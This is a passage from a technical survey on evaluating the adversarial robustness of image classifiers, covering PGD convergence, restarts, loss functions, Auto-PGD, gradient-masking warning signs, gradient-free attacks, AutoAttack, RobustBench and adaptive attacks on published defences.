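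Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images. Around some of them, the paired network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. The attack made less progress with each step and needed more steps to cause an error, but it still succeeded. At ε = 16/255, both networks had almost zero accuracy.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also varied the number of restarts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, under attacks aimed at a random wrong class with ε = 16/255. The first attack uses a step size of 2/255, and the other two use 4/255.

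| Model | Clean | 10 steps, 1 run | 400 steps, 1 run | 400 steps, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model was the most accurate of the four under the ten-step attack, but it was much less accurate than both adversarially trained models under the strongest attack. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, or two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

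Pairing did somewhat better on CIFAR-10. A network that combined it with ordinary training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, against 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether such gains reflected real robustness or a distorted loss surface that their attack had not fully overcome.

### Reading a convergence curve

An attack has converged when further steps no longer change the result. To check this, an evaluator plots the average loss and the robust accuracy after each step, and continues the attack until both curves are flat. One curve can flatten before the other. The loss may keep rising on images the model already misclassifies, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy may also stay level for a while as the loss rises on images the model still classifies correctly, but not yet enough to change the model's answer.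 Plotting the loss on these correctly classified images separately therefore helps.

A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving. The attack may have found the worst case, but it may also be stuck at a poor local maximum, stepping back and forth across a better one, or getting a zero gradient, in which case the curve is flat from the first step. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, with step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε, on the neural level sets model, whose gradient is almost entirely zero. Every version left accuracy at 78.94%, about twice the accuracy under the logit margin loss.

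A fixed step size can also make the loss level off too early. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on robust models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than an attack with a varying step size reached. A loss that stays flat for hundreds of steps can therefore still be well below its maximum.

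Durgule (2026) found that models of different robustness can have similar loss curves, but the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the robust accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. The two small classifiers, trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, had average losses after 20 steps that differed by only 0.052, and robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. At ε = 0.1 their robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect their loss curves to be similar.

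Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified, and found that this separated the models more clearly. The undefended model misclassified most of the images it had originally classified correctly at the first step, while the model trained with ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The timing also helps show whether the attack has converged, because if new images are still being misclassified in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably succeed on more.

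A third measurement compared gradient directions at successive steps. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the model trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust one. Durgule takes this as evidence that a robust model does not need steady gradients. Since PGD was the only attack in the study, the low similarity could also mean that the second model is partly masking its gradients.

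### What restarts add

Suppose that one run of an attack, from a random starting point, breaks a certain image with probability p. The chance that at least one of r runs breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

With p = 0.2 and r = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The formula assumes that every run has the same, independent chance p of success. This holds for repeated runs on one image if each starts from a fresh random point, but it fails across a set of images because some are harder to break than others. If every image has p = 0.2, one run breaks 20% of them on average and ten runs break 89%. If half the images have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, one run still breaks 20%, but ten runs break just under 50%. Whenever p varies between images, using its average in the formula overestimates how many images restarts will break.

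Mosbach and colleagues' tests of logit squeezing, a related defence that penalises large logits, show how much the chance of surviving an attack run can vary between images. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the defended network kept 70.6% accuracy under 40 small steps and 39.0% under 200 larger ones. With 10,000 restarts of the longer attack, accuracy fell to 5.0%. If every digit had the same 39% chance of surviving each run, accuracy would have fallen below 0.01% after only ten restarts.

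They also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual digits, using a network trained to give similar logits to random pairs of clean images. For some digits, the attack succeeded only from a few good starting points. This differs from the narrow clusters of losses that Mądry and colleagues found, so an evaluator cannot assume that enough restarts for one model will be enough for another. If each run has a 0.1% chance of breaking a digit, ten runs have about a 1% chance, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs.

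Ten thousand runs of 200 steps require 2 million gradient computations per digit. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators with limited computing time to tune the optimiser, loss and step size using one run, then use the remaining time for restarts. On the public MNIST challenge model, 50 runs of 100 steps had reduced accuracy to 89.62%. With better settings, the same number of runs and steps reduced it to 89.03%.

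### Three losses under rescaling

Multiplying all the logits by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy but not one that uses the logit margin (here the highest wrong logit minus the true class's). Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) does not change at all:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly and positive when it doesn't. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, on a correctly classified image, the gap between the two largest logits always equals the numerator. Dividing by that gap would make the loss −1 for every such image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow.

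As an example, suppose a three-class model gives the true class a logit of 6 and the other two classes logits of 4 and 1. The table shows each loss, computed in 32-bit arithmetic, before and after the logits are multiplied by 100.

| Loss | Original logits | Logits × 100 | Effect on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0 | becomes zero |
| Logit margin | −2 | −200 | 100 times larger |
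| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 | none |

After rescaling, the cross-entropy is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. The logit margin has a larger gradient, but L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so the extra size doesn't change its steps unless the logits are made so small that this gradient rounds to zero too.

DLR resists rescaling, but it is not the best loss for every model. The next table shows robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's tests, each attacked with 100 steps of PGD with momentum, a step size of ε/4 and five restarts.

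| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |
| Pang and colleagues' replacement for cross-entropy training | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |

Each loss gives the strongest attack on at least one of these models. Across all 43 models with an L∞ budget, average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the logit margin and 50.47% with DLR. Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures were less severe. When they compared the best attack for each loss, accuracy under the logit margin was up to 21 points higher than under DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

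An attack can also use several losses in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a version of PGD that switches losses partway through. Compared with the corresponding single-loss attacks, combining cross-entropy with the logit margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

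### Attacking each wrong class

An untargeted attack tends to move towards whichever wrong class is closest at the current point, but the budget may be too small to reach that class. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has one input value and three classes. Within the budget, raising the input brings class 1 closer to the true class but never past it, while lowering the input lets class 2 overtake the true class. An attack on the logit margin therefore succeeds if it starts below the clean input, but if it starts above, it climbs to the upper edge of the budget and fails. With two random starts, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. An attack that raises only class 2's logit relative to the true class's succeeds from any starting point.

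The MultiTargeted attack runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, maximising z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class y. If the logits are linear throughout the allowed region, none of these differences has a local maximum below its global one, so one run per wrong class is certain to find the worst case. In a test on a million random linear models with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and MultiTargeted found one in all of them.

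Adversarially trained networks are often nearly linear within the perturbation budget. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, MultiTargeted, which tries each class as a target, left 44.05% accuracy and tuned PGD left 44.51%. Each attack used 180,000 gradients per image. On a TRADES model, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On the MNIST challenge model, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this model was far from linear, so trying many starting points helped more than trying each class.

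On ImageNet, a network with extra "denoising" layers appeared more robust than a standard network when tested with ordinary PGD, but the two appeared about equally robust when tested with MultiTargeted.

ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every image, so evaluators usually attack only those with the highest logits. Croce and Hein attack nine, using a targeted form of DLR:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

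The denominator averages the third- and fourth-largest logits so that the loss still varies when the target is the third-ranked class. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the targeted attack left less accuracy than five untargeted runs on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on a model left with 35.93% accuracy by the targeted attack and 48.41% by the untargeted runs. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually stronger. The nine targeted runs took almost twice as much computation as the five untargeted ones, but this probably explains little of the gain, since Gowal and colleagues found that adding restarts to ordinary PGD soon stopped helping on their CIFAR-10 models.

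### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD chooses the step size during the attack, so the evaluator sets only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, which let it explore the whole allowed region, and carries over a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
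- The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, becoming more frequent as the attack moves from exploring to refining its best result. An attack that steps back and forth across a peak raises the loss on about half its steps, so the first condition detects it. The second detects longer cycles in which most steps raise the loss but the best value never improves.

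Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes, using the same numbers of steps and restarts. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models on which steps of 2ε worked best throughout. Steps this long make PGD behave like a random search partly guided by the gradient, and Croce and Hein take their success as a sign that the defence has masked its gradients. Auto-PGD's automatic settings therefore remove one source of error, but the attack still depends on a useful gradient and a suitable loss.

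### Attacks with limited computation

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so 20 to 100 steps take about 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. Taking fewer steps is the simplest way to save computation, but it weakens the attack. Hou, Gao and Liu instead skip parts of the network on steps where little has changed (*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, 2025).

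The paper that introduced the Spiking-PGD attack reports how much each layer's values changed between attack steps in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In one of the last layers, the relative change was 9.1% at the start of the attack and 0.7% three steps later. Spiking-PGD recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a chosen threshold, and otherwise reuses the previous output. Reusing an output would normally make the gradient through that layer zero, so the attack supplies an approximate gradient, much as BPDA does.

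On three image datasets, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary iterative attacks that used the same amount of computation, especially when that amount was small. Hou and colleagues measure computation as the share of layer computations that the attack performs in full, which may not match the time saved. Their reference attack has only 20 steps, so the method is better suited to training and early tuning than to a final measurement of robustness.

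They also used the attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and state that it matches ordinary PGD training with 30% of the computation. Their detailed results support a smaller reduction.

| Training attack | Share of full computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Threshold that falls quickly | 56% | 81.09% | 48.88% |
| Constant threshold of 0.025 | 45% | 80.52% | 48.78% |
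| Threshold that falls slowly | 28% | 85.25% | 43.66% |

The run that used 28% of the computation lost about five points of robust accuracy. Of the runs that matched ordinary PGD training, the one that needed the least computation used 45%.

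## How to tell that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often tell whether a model is robust or an attack has failed by comparing attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. If the weaker attack succeeds more often, something has gone wrong with the stronger one.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that a working attack should not produce.

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one. Recomputing the gradient should help, so a multi-step attack that loses has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss. On one ballot-reading network, for example, FGSM brought accuracy to zero while PGD left it at 100%.
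- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although a white-box attacker could have run the same attack. Thermometer encoding showed this sign. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, point out that Defense-GAN did too.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, when it could simply have replaced them with images from another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
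- A much larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single answer, so its worst-case accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. If accuracy stays above 10% under an attack with this budget, the attack must have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

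A warning sign shows that an attack failed, but the attack's own settings may be the cause. On an undefended network, Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack did worse than FGSM at very large budgets, probably because it took too few small steps.

Some signs of a failed attack show up only when an evaluator runs both one-step and multi-step attacks and compares the results. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, was originally tested only with single gradient steps, so there was no multi-step result to compare. Athalye and colleagues used a multi-step attack that averaged ten gradients per step and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015.

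### Estimating the gradient from outputs

If a model's gradients are useless, an attacker can estimate better ones by changing the input and watching the output. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the input values at once. Uesato and colleagues used it to minimise a function f(x), such as the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Each step draws n random directions v₁ to vₙ, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

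gᵢ = vᵢ · (f(x + hvᵢ) − f(x − hvᵢ)) / (2h),

where h is a small distance. The attack averages these estimates, moves against the average and projects the result onto the budget:

x ← Project(x − α · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n).

The general formula divides by each entry of vᵢ instead of multiplying by it, which makes no difference when the entries are ±1. But with the normally distributed directions that earlier attacks on neural networks used, dividing by an entry near zero would make the result enormous.

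To see why the average works, suppose f is linear with gradient g. The difference quotient is g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, and multiplying it by vₖ gives gₖ plus terms such as g₁v₁vₖ. These extra terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average.

When an attack estimates the gradient from random directions, its estimate of each entry includes extra terms from the other entries, and these cancel slowly as more directions are averaged. In a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient entries all have size 0.01, the extra terms have a standard deviation of about 0.55 for one direction, 55 times the size of an entry. Averaging over 256 directions gives the right sign for about 61% of the entries, and averaging over 8,192 raises this to about 95%. With 8,192 directions, each attack step needs 16,384 forward passes, whereas backpropagation computes the exact gradient in one backward pass.

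SPSA can succeed where the exact gradient is zero because it compares points a finite distance apart. In the earlier example of rounding a pixel to the nearest tenth, where the loss is the square of the rounded value, the true gradient at 0.52 is zero. With h = 0.05, the loss is 0.36 at 0.57 and 0.25 at 0.47, so SPSA estimates a slope of (0.36 − 0.25) / 0.1 = 1.1. With h = 0.01, both points round to 0.5 and the estimate is zero, so an evaluator should try several values of h.

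Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA, a gradient-free optimiser, reliably produced adversarial examples. They think the choice of gradient-free optimiser matters little, since any adversarial example proves that the model makes an error, whatever method found it.

SPSA has since become a common check on adversarially trained models. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran SPSA for 40 steps with a batch size of 8,192 on its strongest model. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The two attacks usually reached similar losses on the same image, and SPSA rarely did better. This is good evidence that the model's gradients were not masked, because masking should have left many images on which SPSA did better.

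### Random search and transferred examples

Square Attack proposes a random change to a square patch of the image, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change only if the true class's lead has shrunk. It does not estimate a gradient. Like SPSA, it can jump across a flat region where the gradient is zero, but it needs far fewer queries than SPSA. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05, and it succeeded on 99.38% of images after 112 queries on average.

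Square Attack, a random search, is usually weaker than PGD on a model with useful gradients. If it is stronger, as it was on the unstable TRADES models, the gradients are probably masked. They may still be partly masked when Square Attack is weaker, because PGD can beat a random search without coming close to the worst-case perturbation.

A transfer attack does not use gradients or scores from the model under test, so a defence cannot weaken it by distorting them. Its success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the model under test, so a failed transfer attack may mean only that the evaluator chose a poor substitute.

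These comparisons should be made image by image, since averages can hide a failure. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a transfer attack breaks 30. The white-box attack looks stronger, so the totals show no sign of failure. But if the white-box attack missed 20 of the 30 images that the transfer attack broke, it failed on at least 20 images that it could have broken, and true robust accuracy is at most 30%.

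### When the software discards a success

An attack can find an adversarial example and still be counted as a failure if it returns the last image it reached instead of an earlier one that fooled the model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) classes this as a failure in how the attack carries out its search, and separates such failures from those caused by the shape of the loss, such as obfuscated gradients.

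The one-dimensional example used to explain PGD shows how this happens. With steps of 0.25, the attack ends up alternating between losses of 0.9775 and 0.99. If the model errs only when the loss exceeds 0.98, the attack succeeds after an even number of steps and fails after an odd number.

An attack can find an image that fools the model but end on one that does not. The indicator for this fault is 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise. Keeping any adversarial example the attack finds fixes the fault. In 2021, it affected the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

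AutoAttack had a related problem. If it found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. This is harmless when the evaluator attacks a model directly, but in a transfer test the evaluator then submits unaltered images to the target, which makes the target look more robust than it is. Returning the altered image with the highest loss would avoid this.

### What a passed check is worth

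Papers that propose defences often present the absence of warning signs as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues caution that their list of these signs may not cover every case of masked gradients, and several of these papers show that passing a check can be weak evidence of robustness.

Lamb and colleagues added small denoising networks between a classifier's layers. To test for masking, they trained such a classifier on PGD examples of clothing images and confirmed that attacks succeeded when ε was large enough. But many of their main results came from networks they trained and tested with FGSM. On the clothing images, FGSM accuracy was 89.86% at ε = 0.1 and 91.31% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it was 81.80% at ε = 0.03 and still 80.47% at ε = 0.3, which allows each pixel to change by up to 76 levels.

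These figures resemble the warning sign about larger budgets, but they do not strictly meet its definition because Lamb and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget. Still, 80% accuracy at ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 is hard to believe, and label leaking is a likely explanation when a network is both trained and tested on FGSM examples. The successful large-budget attack on a PGD-trained network is not evidence that these figures are reliable.

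A large-budget test is a weak check even on the right model. A network may distort its gradient only near the clean image, and a large enough budget lets the attack move beyond that region. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) states that accuracy should approach zero as the budget grows, but counts its defence as passing because accuracy decreases. This is a weaker result, which a partly masked model could also produce.

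Papers also disagree about how extra steps should affect an attack's success. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists rising success with more steps as a sign that gradients are not masked. *MemLoss* instead treats the lack of a rise as reassuring. Its accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after 1,000, and 20 restarts lowered it only to 51.82%. Both can be right, because success should rise at first and then level off. But a stuck attack also levels off, so a plateau is weak evidence that the defence is sound. In its main tests, *MemLoss* reports 52.97% accuracy under PGD with restarts and 49.79% under AutoAttack. An ordinary TRADES model has a similar gap, which is better evidence for the defence than the plateau.

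Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) test the signs more clearly in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. Their defence, A3, is a module that rescales values inside an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell as the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 200 and as ε rose from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack was weaker than the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. They conclude from these three checks that A3 does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

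They also switched the module off in a network trained with it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Trained without A3 | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 85.11% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 57.78% | 62.43% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 48.87% | 57.01% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 30 steps | 48.19% | 51.62% | 52.33% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 46.72% | 47.28% |

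Although the defence had passed all three checks, switching the module on raised accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD but by only 0.6 points under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. A3 as a whole improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.0 points, mostly because of how it changed training. The checks test whether attacks come in the expected order, which they can do even when the best PGD result is almost 10 points too high.

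Testing with a different attack can change how defences rank. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training methods that give more weight to important images tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA. The MMA method had the highest accuracy under some attacks on several datasets, but under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in every case, its accuracy was 5.9 to 12.2 points lower than that of the paper's own method.

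*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that no list of checks can prove a defence is robust, because an evaluator may not yet have found the attack that works. It proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients, not only whether it does. Gonçalves and colleagues cite k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in a layer, as a defence that later evaluators found to obfuscate its gradients.

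### Defences that mislead gradient-free attacks

SPSA and Square Attack rely on the scores a model returns, and a defence can falsify those scores without changing the model's answers. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, does this by altering the margin, which is the top class's score minus the runner-up's. If m is the true margin and τ is a fixed interval length, its first version shows the attacker

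2⌊m/τ⌋τ + τ − m,

where ⌊m/τ⌋ is m/τ rounded down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who has made progress therefore sees the margin grow and rejects the change.

Attackers can get around this by looking for larger margins instead of smaller ones. AAA's designers responded with AAA-sine, which makes the displayed margin rise in some places and fall in others. They claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) refuted that claim in *Dashed Line Defense* by making Square Attack reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress.

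Their own defence divides each interval into narrow bands, and the displayed margin alternates between moving with the true margin and moving against it from one band to the next. At their settings, a true margin of 3.1 appears as 0.87, while a much better attack image with a true margin of 1 appears as 2.5. The annealing attack sometimes accepts a change that looks worse, but less often as it proceeds. The table gives accuracy for one ImageNet network after up to 2,500 queries at ε = 0.05.

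| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, first version | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverses when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Annealing | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues treat 66.3% accuracy as their defence's worst case. But the annealing attack left the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so most of the 66.3% reflects a weak attack. The defence never changes the predicted class, so every image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. Since the standard attack found such images for 96.9% of the test set, the defended network's accuracy is at most 3.1% against an attacker who can see the true scores.

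For each query, Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense returns false scores that are close to the true ones and keep the same top class. It searches for scores whose margin has a gradient pointing as far as possible from the true margin's gradient. On CIFAR-10, it cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.38% to 30.71%.

The defence slows the search but doesn't stop it, because most of the attacker's decisions are still correct. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the displayed and true gradients stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. At 28 degrees, the attacker misjudges a small step in a random direction about 16% of the time.

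Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet vision transformer. One averaged ten outputs per query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other reversed direction when stuck and succeeded on 30.12%, which they report as the worst case. But the standard Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% with the same network and defence. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is a warning sign. Averaging could not help here, because the defence is deterministic and returns the same output all ten times.

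Neither of these 2026 defences would mislead an evaluator who runs the attack on the model's scores before the defence alters them. Attacks that use only the predicted class also avoid the false scores, though they usually need more queries.

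## Standard attack suites and attacks designed for one defence

A warning sign shows that an attack has failed, but it doesn't show which attack would work. Some researchers run the same varied set of attacks on every model so that readers can compare results across papers. Others study each defence and design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because most papers tested their defences only with PGD or something weaker, often with poorly chosen settings. AutoAttack leaves the user nothing to adjust. It runs four attacks on each image:

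- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for a single run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted difference-of-logits ratio, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, a minimum-change attack that treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and steps towards it, also for 100 steps against each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

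An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The three gradient-based attacks take 1,900 steps per image in total.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the models' designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The exception was Qin and colleagues' model, which kept 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a published figure of 52.81%. The published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradients per image.

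The table gives accuracy for six of the models. Five are CIFAR-10 models with ε of about 8/255, and the other is an MNIST model with ε = 0.3.

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
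| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues' replacement for cross-entropy training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The main reason for combining the attacks is that they fail on different models. FAB did not break any images on k-winners-take-all, and the cross-entropy attack barely lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' model. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable, never leaving accuracy more than 12 points above the best attack's result, while the largest gap for cross-entropy was 89 points. Combining attacks also helps when each breaks a similar number of images, because they break different ones. On bilateral adversarial training, the four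 together left accuracy about 2 points lower than FAB alone.

For defences that behave randomly, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, as in EOT. They dropped FAB because its examples lie so close to the class boundary that a small random variation can make them fail. On all nine such models, they measured lower accuracy than had been reported, by more than 10 points on seven.

### RobustBench

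*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its most commonly reported ranking is for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The leaderboard covers more than 120 models, and researchers can download more than 80 of them to attack the same weights.

The argument for a common test is that adaptive attacks vary too much between papers for their results to be compared. If one team reports 60% accuracy under its own attack and another reports 55% under a different one, the first defence may be stronger or its attack may be weaker. RobustBench also restricts which models it admits, to exclude defences that only make gradients useless to an attacker.

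In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the most robust CIFAR-10 model kept 59.53% accuracy at 8/255, and the only ImageNet model tested under L∞ kept 27.6% at 4/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported leading CIFAR-10 scores of around 60% of the baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but points out that it lists no undefended models, so readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy a defence loses.

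### One attack, several implementations

A standard attack helps only if everyone runs the same version of it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. They allowed each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and kept its default settings, except for a few changes needed to fit that limit.

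They scored each implementation against the smallest adversarial change that any of the attacks had found for each image. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ the budget at which these best results bring accuracy to zero. If A is the area under a curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀, the score is

optimality = (ρε₀ − A for this attack) / (ρε₀ − A for the best results).

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 pixel levels, so ρε₀ is 9. If the best results have an area of 4 and an attack has an area of 5, the attack's optimality is 4/5, or 80%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

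Auto-PGD scored very differently depending on whose code they ran.

| Norm and dataset | Higher score | Lower score | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART library) | ART uses five random starts, the original one |
| L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) | AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio, the original cross-entropy |
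| L∞, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) | same as for L2 |

The ART version is not necessarily wrong. Its extra starts used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets, but they might have helped with more computation. If a paper specifies only "Auto-PGD with default settings", it could have used any of these versions. Cinà and colleagues also found outright errors, including three implementations that crashed under certain conditions. No attack reached 100% optimality, which supports combining several. Targeted Auto-PGD came closest under L∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet.

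### Thirteen defences

Adaptive attacks can also fail to expose a defence's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented them all with existing attack methods. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. However, they report that three of the thirteen papers in their sample had no analysis of adaptive attacks. Many of the others had reused an attack from an earlier study without adapting it to the new defence.

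The table shows five of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | averaged gradients over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes, which combine several networks | 57% | under 5% | removed numerically unstable steps and used the logit margin |
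| Ensemble of networks trained to be diverse | 48.4% | 0% | larger steps, more of them, and a second kind of attack |
| ME-Net with adversarial training, which drops pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50% | 32% | averaged 40 gradients per step |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% | computed gradients through the blending |

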